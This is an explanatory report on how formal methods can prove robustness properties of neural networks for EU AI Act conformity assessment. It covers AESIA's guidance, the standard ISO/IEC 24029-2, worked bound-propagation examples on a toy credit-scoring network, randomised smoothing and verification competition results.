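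AESIA also lists the main kinds of formal method. Solvers turn a network's calculations into logical or numerical constraints and search for an input that breaks the property. Optimisation techniques such as branch and bound divide the problem into smaller pieces. Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of inputs with a simpler shape, such as a box, and calculates which outputs that shape could produce. Other methods analyse uncertainty to show whether a network behaves steadily between its training points.

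Whichever method the provider uses, an attempt can end in a proof that the property holds throughout the domain, in a counterexample, or without an answer. AESIA points out that an incomplete method can fail to prove a property that does hold, so an undecided case is evidence of neither a defect nor robustness. If a provider attempts 1,000 local proofs and reports 900 successes, the assessor needs to know how many of the other 100 produced counterexamples and how many ran out of time.

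AESIA also distinguishes white-box methods, which need the network's structure and weights, from black-box methods, which only need to run the model on chosen inputs. A notified body could therefore use black-box methods without access to the weights, even on an encrypted model. AESIA concedes that these methods can be less precise, but this understates the difficulty. Results for chosen inputs prove nothing about the inputs in between unless the assessor knows something else about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change. The assessor would usually need the weights to establish such a limit.

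A proof can also fail to hold for the product because computers round numbers and many verification tools don't account for this. AESIA warns that software that prepares a model for a particular device may reorder calculations or reduce their precision, and recommends checking the effect when the model is deployed. For a provider that files a proof, "the exact version of the model" should therefore include the hardware and numerical format.

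### Did Europe adopt it?

An international standard has no special status under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC can adopt one as a European standard without changing its text, and they began to do so with ISO/IEC 24029-2. BSI, the British standards body, recorded a proposal for the adoption in *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*. In July 2022 it issued a draft for public comment, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), which already bore the letters "EN", used to mark a European standard.

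The European adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2 appears to have stalled at the preliminary stage. CEN-CENELEC's register entry, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, shows prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2 at that stage, with a review that closed on 10 January 2023. ISO and IEC published the international version in August 2023, and AESIA cited that version in December 2025. Luxembourg's sheet of July 2026 includes the 24029 series among the international standards but not among the European ones, although it lists only the major projects.

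Part 1 did complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). But it is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements, so it can't bring a presumption of conformity.

Unless CEN and CENELEC revive the adoption of Part 2, the Commission can't cite it as a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it in full gets no presumption of conformity. The provider can still name it in the technical documentation as the method it used. This has some practical value because an assessor who has never seen a proof about a neural network can at least check the provider's procedure against a recognised text.

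Adoption alone wouldn't have been enough. The Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to base harmonised standards on international ones only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. It has already found ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of their management systems. That objection would apply less directly to ISO/IEC 24029-2, which concerns the behaviour of a neural network.

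Other obstacles would be harder to overcome. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers only neural networks, whereas Article 15 applies to high-risk systems of every kind. It also leaves the provider to decide how large a perturbation the system should withstand and for how many inputs, even though it helps with choosing and running a proof. Those choices determine whether the robustness is "appropriate" under Article 15. The standard's most realistic route into EU law is for Part 5 to incorporate its definitions and procedures and add criteria for those choices.

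### AESIA's advice to providers

With no harmonised standard available, AESIA's robustness guide is among the more detailed official advice on the subject. AESIA developed it in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme where companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the Digital Omnibus, but it gives an idea of what a supervisor might expect.

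AESIA wrote that a provider can use statistical analysis to demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under any circumstances, but needs some form of formal analysis to prove it.

It also gives local and global properties equal importance for high-risk systems and calls for providers to verify both. Local checks reveal weak spots that the provider can repair during development, while verifying global properties gives guarantees for the whole expected range of inputs. Both analyses should account for reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the credit-scoring company, this could mean extending the domain to include applicants who enter monthly income in the yearly income box.

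AESIA probably didn't mean to oblige every provider of a high-risk system to produce a formal proof. Its advice would do so if read literally, because AESIA describes global properties as guarantees that hold with certainty for all possible inputs. But it tied the advice to the state of the art for the type of model, the system's purpose and its risks. It also defined verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, which doesn't have to involve a proof. For planning the assessment, it allowed statistical, formal or empirical methods, or a combination of them.

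One of its two worked examples shows how easily a provider may decide against proofs. A company is building a system to help decide which employees to promote. It chooses reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance as the properties to assess and sets a threshold for each. It concludes it can't develop a suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical methods instead. AESIA gives little explanation for this conclusion. The example cites an annex for the reason, but the cited section discusses uncertainty in data and models, not the limits of formal methods.

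The choice is surprising, because AESIA also wrote that at least one formal method can analyse most types of data that neural networks process. A footnote elsewhere in the guide may explain it, warning that tables that mix numbers, symbols and text can rule out formal methods because they have so many rows and the variation within each row is hard to estimate. Free text is a real obstacle, but the number of rows is a weaker one. It matters if the provider wants a separate local proof for every employee, whereas a global property depends on the model and the permitted ranges, not on the number of people in the table. A promotion model that uses only years of service, appraisal scores and completed training would be a reasonable candidate for a proof, for instance that a better appraisal never lowers an employee's ranking score.

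The substitutes in the example are also weak. The company analyses its results with AUC, which measures how well a model ranks suitable candidates above unsuitable ones, and lift, which measures how much better the model does than random selection. Both measure predictive performance, and they indicate robustness only if the company recalculates them after disturbing the inputs and compares the results.

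AESIA's other example is a system that helps the police detect false crime reports, and here AESIA does claim to use a formal method. The provider takes a control group of reports already labelled true or false and counts how often certain words occur in them. It uses these counts to build a function that labels every report in the group correctly. It then compares the AI system's predictions with the function's, on both the control group and other reports. AESIA classifies this as an incomplete, deterministic, black-box formal method.

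The provider only compares two predictors on a sample, which is not formal verification, and the function itself may be wrong outside the control group. In the same example, the provider also replaces 5 per cent of the words in selected reports at random and checks how the system responds, which is a useful robustness test. Neither of AESIA's examples contains a proof, so a provider that copied the second one and called the result formal verification would mislead its assessor.

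AESIA's advice on documentation is more useful. AESIA asks providers to record the permitted ranges of input and output data, and to update the file with new results after each retraining, relevant modification or change in how the system operates. A provider needs the same information to state the domain of a proof and to show which version of the model the proof covers.

### "Certifying" robustness

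AESIA's guide has a short section on certifying the robustness of models. It says that a provider may certify robustness before and after the model goes into operation, and suggests two licences and a seal as ways to establish "certain guarantees". The section's title could mislead readers, because the section describes neither a proof, which is what researchers mean by "certified", nor the certificate that a notified body issues after a conformity assessment.

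The licences are the Hippocratic License and RAIL, short for Responsible AI Licenses. Both set conditions on what people may do with software or a model, for example by forbidding harmful uses. Such a licence can't show that a model withstands noise or attack. The seal comes from a foundation that works on AI ethics, and AESIA doesn't explain how a model qualifies for it.

The section's technical examples are mostly ways of training a more robust model. One is stability training, which helps image models cope with compression, rescaling and cropping. Another is adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately misleading inputs to the training data. Such methods often work, but the provider still has to produce evidence that they worked.

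AESIA mentions formal methods in this section only as a possible way to monitor a system in operation, and notes that they tend to need more processing power, memory and energy than other methods. A provider with a proof would do better to present it under verification and validation, and to state the domain, the property and the undecided cases in full.

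## What a mathematical proof can establish about a neural network

Proofs about neural networks usually establish local robustness, meaning that small enough changes to one chosen input don't alter the output. A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The best-studied activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training has set the weights, the network is one long formula, which a verification tool can analyze for many inputs at once.

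### Local robustness in symbols

Let f be a classifier, x₀ the chosen input and ε the largest change that the model must withstand. Following the definition that Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give for their verification tool, f is locally robust at x₀ if:

class of f(x) = class of f(x₀), for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single number of the input. For a photograph, the condition lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. Researchers also limit the straight-line distance, ‖x − x₀‖₂, which measures the combined size of all the changes.

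The result is meaningful only if ε is well chosen. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, that a negligible ε reveals little about real robustness, while a large one can change the input so much that it truly belongs to another class.

Verification tools usually reduce the condition to whether one number is positive. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this number as the network's score for the original class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the difference stays above zero for every permitted input, the class never changes, and any permitted input that makes it negative is a counterexample.

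*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) calls a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time for every network. Soundness should matter more to an assessor, because an unsound verifier can certify a faulty product, while an incomplete one leaves some questions open.

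### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the credit-scoring company has a tiny network with two inputs. Income x₁ is on a scale where 1 means 100,000 euros, and debt x₂ is on a scale where 1 means 50,000 euros. The network computes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2

The network approves an applicant if y is above 0. An applicant who earns 60,000 euros and owes 10,000 has the input (0.6, 0.2). This gives h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 0.3 and y = 0.3, so the network approves. The company wants to know whether it would still approve if each input changed by up to 0.1, which is 10,000 euros of income and 5,000 euros of debt.

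The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number with a range and calculates the resulting ranges through the network. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ at its highest, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Similarly, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on y combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.1. The upper bound is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. This range includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

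No applicant in the region gets −0.1, because h₁ is as small as 0.2 only when income is 0.5, and h₂ is as large as 0.5 only when income is 0.7. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons having the same income as input. In an extreme case given by Lemesle and colleagues, x lies between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always zero. The method is sound but incomplete, and it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

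Linear bound propagation keeps the formulas instead of only the ranges. Both sums are positive throughout the region, so both ReLUs are active, meaning that they simply pass their input on. The company can therefore write h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and substitute both into the last line:

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7 − 2x₂

Income cancels out. Since debt lies between 0.1 and 0.3, y lies between 0.1 and 0.5. It is always above zero, which proves that the network approves all of the infinitely many applicants in this range. The formula also shows that approval ends when debt reaches 0.35, so the network is robust at this applicant for any movement below 0.15.

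If the inputs can move by 0.2, the company can find a counterexample. At (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and y is −0.1, so the network refuses the application. This applicant has the same income as before and twice the debt, and a bank might well want to refuse. The counterexample shows that the model breaks the specification, but someone still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

### Branch and bound

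In the region with a movement of 0.1, neither ReLU changed its behaviour. In larger regions, a ReLU may be active for some inputs and inactive (outputting zero) for others. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable, and no single straight line matches it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual remedy of enclosing the ReLU between two lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the tool can adjust the slope of the lower line between 0 and 1. The area between these lines and the true curve is the relaxation error.

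Suppose the company wants to prove that the network approves everyone who earns between 30,000 and 80,000 euros and owes at most 15,000. Now x₁ runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0 to 0.3. The first ReLU still passes its input on, but the sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so the second is unstable. The upper line gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.3). Substituting this into y gives:

y ≥ 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.425

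The right-hand side is lowest at (0.3, 0.3), where it equals −0.025. The attempt fails by a small margin, even though the claim is true.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into two cases. If the second ReLU is active, y = 0.7 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1 because debt is at most 0.3. If it is inactive, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. Every applicant in the region belongs to one of these cases, so the network approves them all.

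A tool does the same thing on a larger scale:

1. Compute a lower bound on the output for the current problem, usually with linear bounds.
2. If the bound is above zero, close this branch as proved.
3. If an input turns up that breaks the property, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the problem, for instance into the active and inactive cases of one unstable ReLU, and treat each part in the same way.

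When no open branches remain, the property holds. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once the tool has split all of them, each remaining part involves only linear formulas, which a standard optimisation method can solve exactly. Boetius and colleagues also describe a version that halves the ranges of the inputs instead of splitting neurons. This version suits networks with few inputs and is easier for a person to follow, because each proved part is a box of inputs.

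### Solver-based search

Another approach is to use a general-purpose solver to check whether the opposite of the property can be true. For the first question about the credit network, the solver would receive the ranges of x₁ and x₂, the formulas for h₁, h₂ and y, and the condition y ≤ 0. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Reluplex* (2017). Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. As *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, Reluplex always keeps a trial value for every variable, even when some conditions fail. It repairs the linear conditions first, then the ReLUs one at a time, and each repair may break another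 condition. When necessary, it splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases.

The method saves time by putting off these splits. With n ReLUs, a solver that tried every combination of active and inactive would have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear problems. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the bounds Reluplex has already derived often show that a ReLU must be active or must be inactive, so Reluplex never needs to split it. In the credit network with a movement of 0.1, both ReLUs must be active, so neither needs to be split.

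Mixed-integer programming turns the same search into an optimisation problem. Meng and colleagues show how to encode each ReLU h = max(0, z) with a switch d that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than z can ever be:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + M·d, h ≤ M·(1 − d)

If d is 0, the first and third conditions force h to equal z. If d is 1, the second and fourth force h to be zero. The solver then looks for the lowest possible output by trying values of the switches, and uses bounds to skip most combinations. Both kinds of solver are complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic. Like branch and bound, they split the problem into cases and discard those that can't contain a counterexample.

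### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right hint. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody knows of one.

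*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right list of active ReLUs. With that list as a hint, the network reduces to linear formulas that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the computer can try every list, and the problem is no longer hard in this sense.

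Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. Small groups of neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a tool that could always find an input with a given output could also solve any such puzzle. Katz and colleagues had already proposed this translation, but the neurons meant to restrict each input to 0 or 1 also let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with a group that outputs zero only when the input is exactly 0 or 1.

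Sälzer and Lange found that the problem remains NP-hard even for simple networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide. Strictly speaking, these results concern the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and the complements of NP problems form the class coNP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification in this sense is coNP-hard for two-layer networks.

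These results are about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which uses 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Three hundred ReLUs allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, so the solver must have ruled out almost all of them without checking them individually.

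### What a timeout means

Meng and colleagues write that a verification tool can usually guarantee only two of soundness, completeness and finishing in a reasonable time. Early tools did not guarantee finishing in a reasonable time. Many later ones gave up completeness rather than soundness, because an unsound tool could report a property as proven when it is false.

In practice, people also run complete tools with a time limit. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the tree of subproblems grows exponentially as a tool splits the problem, so some runs will time out whatever the limit. A complete tool that stops early leaves the case undecided, just as an incomplete tool can. More time, a faster computer or a better order of splitting might settle it.

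A provider that reports timeouts should therefore also give the time limit and the hardware. If the tool split the input ranges, each branch it closed is a complete proof for that part of the region, so the provider can file those proofs and test the rest of the region more heavily.

Lemesle and colleagues keep rounding errors from undermining a proof by rounding each operation in the most pessimistic direction, so the true result always lies within the computed range. This mode of PyRAT works only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that speed up most AI work, and users can turn it off to save time. An assessor who receives a PyRAT proof should ask which mode the provider used.

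### Output limits, monotonicity and fairness

Local robustness is popular partly because it requires little knowledge of the task. When the inputs have a clear physical meaning, a provider can prove more interesting properties. Lemesle and colleagues quote one for ACAS Xu: if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The specification gives exact numbers for "far away" and "much slower", and the proof covers every situation within those limits. The method is the same as for local robustness, but it uses a region of physical values instead of a small box around one input.

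Other properties compare two inputs, such as the earlier rule that a higher income must never lower a credit score. Computer scientists call this kind of rule monotonicity. In symbols, for any two applicants with the same debt, x₁′ ≥ x₁ must imply y′ ≥ y. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use self-composition to check properties that compare two inputs. They place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. A tool can then look for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, though it has twice as many neurons to analyse.

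The credit network fails this test. With debt at 0.4, an income of 0.2 gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.1 and y = 0.1. Raising the income to 0.4 leaves h₁ at zero but raises h₂ to 0.3, so y drops to −0.1. The network therefore approves an applicant who owes 20,000 euros and earns 20,000, but rejects one with the same debt who earns 40,000. The earlier robustness proof did not reveal this because it covered a different region and a different property. The corresponding rule for debt, that more debt never raises the score, holds for every possible income and debt, because higher debt can only lower h₁ or leave it at zero, and can only raise h₂ or leave it at zero.

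Athavale and colleagues explain why the definition of robustness at one input can't simply be extended to every input. A model that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary between the two decisions, and two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it. In the credit network, with income at 0.6, a debt of 0.349 leads to approval and 0.351 to refusal. Every useful classifier with continuous inputs would therefore fail the extended definition, however small ε is. Athavale and colleagues instead require a stable answer only when the network's confidence (the probability it assigns to its chosen class) is above a set level. This makes the property achievable, but a network that is confident and wrong can still satisfy it.

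A fairness requirement can take the same form. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a loan decision that must not change when only a sensitive feature such as gender changes. Boetius and colleagues consider this kind of fairness insufficient because a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the feature from the model. The proof would then succeed, but other features correlated with gender could still produce unequal results.

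### Systems that act repeatedly

A controller's output changes the situation it faces next, so a proof about a single decision isn't enough to show that the system is safe. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes open-loop verification, which examines the network alone, from closed-loop verification, which examines the network together with the machine it controls. It defines safety over a fixed number of time steps: from every permitted starting state, the system must reach a goal at some step (the reach property) and never enter an unsafe state along the way (the avoid property). Closed-loop verification needs a mathematical model of the machine, including limits on outside disturbances.

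A hypothetical warehouse robot approaches a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away. At each step it moves forward by half of its distance beyond 1 metre, so its distance d from the wall becomes d′ = d − 0.5·ReLU(d − 1). If it starts between 2 and 3 metres away, it will be between 1.5 and 2 metres away after one step and between 1.25 and 1.5 metres away after two, and it will never get closer than 1 metre.

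Simple intervals give a false alarm because they treat the robot's distance from the wall and its movement as unrelated. They put the robot between 1 and 2.5 metres from the wall after one step and between 0.25 and 2.5 metres after two, and the error grows with every step. Akinwande and colleagues avoid much of this error by linking all the time steps in one graph, so that their linear bounds track how each state depends on the ones before it. The proof still covers only the chosen number of steps, and it holds for the real robot only if that robot behaves like the model.

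### Proofs about probabilities

A proof can also establish how often a network gives a particular output. Suppose the applicants in the region around (0.6, 0.2) with a movement of 0.2 are spread evenly. Debt in this region ranges from 0 to 0.4, and the network refuses exactly those applicants whose debt is 0.35 or more. It therefore refuses one in eight, an exact proportion calculated without sampling.

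Boetius and colleagues compute such probabilities for larger networks with a form of branch and bound. The tool divides the inputs into boxes and uses bounds to find those where the property certainly holds or certainly fails. Adding up the probabilities of these boxes gives lower and upper limits on the probability that the property holds, and the tool keeps splitting the undecided boxes until the limits are close enough. The method can be used to check demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares how often the model gives a favourable decision to members of a disadvantaged group and of an advantaged one. A common requirement is that the disadvantaged group's rate is at least 0.8 times the advantaged group's.

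The limits hold with certainty, which Boetius and colleagues prefer to a confidence interval for high-risk uses. But the user has to specify how the inputs are distributed, and the proof doesn't check that assumption against the real world. If real applicants tend to have more debt than under the assumed even spread, the network will refuse more than one in eight.

### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far analyse a network's formula, and they quickly become impractical as networks grow. Randomised smoothing does not analyse the formula. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an input, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

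The noise follows the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every input within a straight-line distance R, where:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The standard function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the runner-up gets all the probability the top class doesn't, R is about 1.16 when the top class has a probability of 0.99 and about 0.64 when it has 0.9.

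The theorem works because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst way f could behave, given p_A and p_B, and showed that the top class still remains the most probable as long as the shift is shorter than R. They also showed that R is the largest distance that can be proved from these probabilities alone.

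This part is a proof, but it depends on p_A and p_B, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from noisy copies of each image, using 100 copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a cautious lower limit for p_A. The resulting guarantee has 99.9 per cent confidence for each input, which means the procedure had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a distance within which g wasn't robust. A provider that certified 1,000 inputs this way should expect up to one false certificate on average.

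The certificate applies to the smoothed model g, not to the original model f, so a provider that tests g and then ships f has certified a different product from the one it ships. Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Randomized smoothing is especially attractive for conformity assessment because it doesn't require the weights. The added noise limits how quickly the output of the smoothed classifier g can change, and an assessor usually can't establish such a limit without the weights. A notified body could repeat the certification itself, and would only need to run the base classifier f on noisy inputs of its own choosing.

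Researchers are now trying to reduce the computation that certificates require by weakening the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a quick check that they calibrate on a set of typical inputs. In an ImageNet experiment, ordinary smoothing certified 70 per cent of images with 1,950 model runs each, and the quick check certified 56 per cent with one run each. (Both also used 50 runs to choose the class.) The quick check's guarantee holds only on average. At the setting they used, the check could approve up to 5 per cent of future inputs even though a perturbation had changed the prediction. The researchers state that the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input, class or subgroup. This would be a serious weakness in a system that makes decisions about people, because all the errors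 could fall on one group.

### Why accuracy resists proof

Accuracy is the probability that the model's answer matches the true one:

accuracy = P(f(x) = t), where x is a future input and t is its true label

A verification tool has access to f, but not to the true labels or how often each input will occur, and it can't derive either from the weights.

The deeper problem is defining the correct label. Bollig points out that proving an image classifier correct would require a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog, and that anyone who had such a definition probably wouldn't need the network. In credit scoring, a definition of the correct label can't exist even in principle. Two people with the same income and debt get the same score, but one may repay the loan while the other loses a job and defaults, so no function of income and debt can be right about both.

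On a fixed test set, the provider has the labels and can count the correct answers. Inferring accuracy on future cases from that sample is uncertain and requires statistics. A provider could assume a distribution and a labelling rule and then prove the accuracy with probabilistic verification, but the result would hold only under those assumptions.

The exception is a network that imitates something already specified in full. For the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, a lookup table lists the acceptable decisions, and Lemesle and colleagues describe a property that requires the network's decision to agree with the table for every input. A proof of this property would establish that the network is correct according to the table, but not that the table's decisions keep aircraft apart.

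### What certified accuracy adds

Certified accuracy combines the two kinds of evidence by counting only the correct answers that also have a robustness proof. Suppose the credit-scoring company's model is right about 900 of 1,000 past applicants in a test. For 700 of those 900, the tool proves that no change within ε alters the decision. For 120 it finds a counterexample, and for 80 it runs out of time. Ordinary accuracy is 90 per cent and certified accuracy is 70 per cent. If an attacker could choose the worst permitted change for every applicant, the model would still be right about at least 700 and at most 780 of them.

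An ordinary attack test can't supply the lower figure, because it shows only that certain attacks failed. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust. Stronger attacks can't reduce certified accuracy, which already accounts for every change within ε, including those from attacks not yet invented. Timeouts count against the model, so certified accuracy may understate its robustness.

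The best smoothed ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues built for a distance of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 49 per cent. A distance of 0.5 is small, equivalent to changing a single pixel by half of its full range. Their classifier for a distance of 3 needed more noise, which reduced its ordinary accuracy to 44 per cent, and its certified accuracy was 12 per cent. A provider that wants a larger proved distance may therefore have to accept more mistakes on normal inputs, although Article 15 requires both accuracy and robustness.

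Certified accuracy is still measured on a sample, so it applies to future inputs only as far as the sample represents them. It also assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the region around each input. That assumption is reasonable for a faint change to a photograph, but much less so for the applicant whose debt doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 euros. A model that gave the same answer at both debt levels might be wrong at one of them.

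## What verification tools have achieved in experiments

Most public evidence on how well verification tools work comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Teams submit tools, and the organisers run them on the same problems, using cloud computers that cost the same to rent. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen.

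The problems come in sets called benchmarks, and the number of benchmarks has also grown. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) counted 20 in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. There were 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026.

### Rules and results

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it reaches no answer. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, and a valid one settles any disagreement between tools. They have no such check for proofs, so a tool that reports a property as proved keeps its points unless another tool finds a counterexample.

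α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in all three years. It runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics card. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, of which α,β-CROWN proved 59 per cent, refuted 35 per cent and left 6 per cent unanswered, with one wrong answer. In 2025 it proved 55 per cent of 2,699 problems, refuted 40 per cent and left 5 per cent unanswered. The slightly larger unanswered share doesn't mean that the tool got worse, because several hard benchmarks joined the main track in between. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs used in both years, the share it settled rose from 65 to 80 per cent.

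These percentages don't measure how robust the networks are, because the researchers who propose a benchmark choose its properties. For CIFAR-100, they left out every image that a simple method could verify. Nearly a third of the 2026 problems also come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, which uses a very small network.

The winner's results on nine of the 2026 benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

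| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | about 2 minutes on average | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| ml4acopf (electricity grids) | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes on average | 62 | 6 | 1 |
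| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1 to about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT (photographs, transformer networks) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
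| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A provider without specialist staff would probably achieve less than this. Konstantin Kaulen, a lead author of the 2026 competition report, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample, then tries one linear bounding method and then another, without branch and bound. It settled 46 per cent of the main-track problems. The winning teams could also tune their tools to the benchmarks, and the organisers have said they want to reduce such tuning.

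### Small networks and decision trees

Networks with a few meaningful inputs are the most promising candidates for proof. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, checking a single property could take days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

NN4Sys is closer to the credit-scoring example. Its networks do jobs such as estimating how many records a database query will return, and some of its specifications require a larger input to give a larger output, just as a higher income should never lower a credit score. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties. In a separate 2026 benchmark that tested monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's older specification language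 couldn't express a property involving two runs of the same network, but a new version can.

The competition has no benchmark for credit scoring or recruitment. Judging by these similar networks, though, a provider whose model has a few dozen numerical inputs can reasonably hope to establish whether the model satisfies a rule across its whole input range. The grid benchmark is also encouraging, since electricity supply is one of the Act's Annex III areas. Its specifications limit how far a network's suggested settings may violate a power grid's physical constraints, which is a more useful guarantee than an unchanged label.

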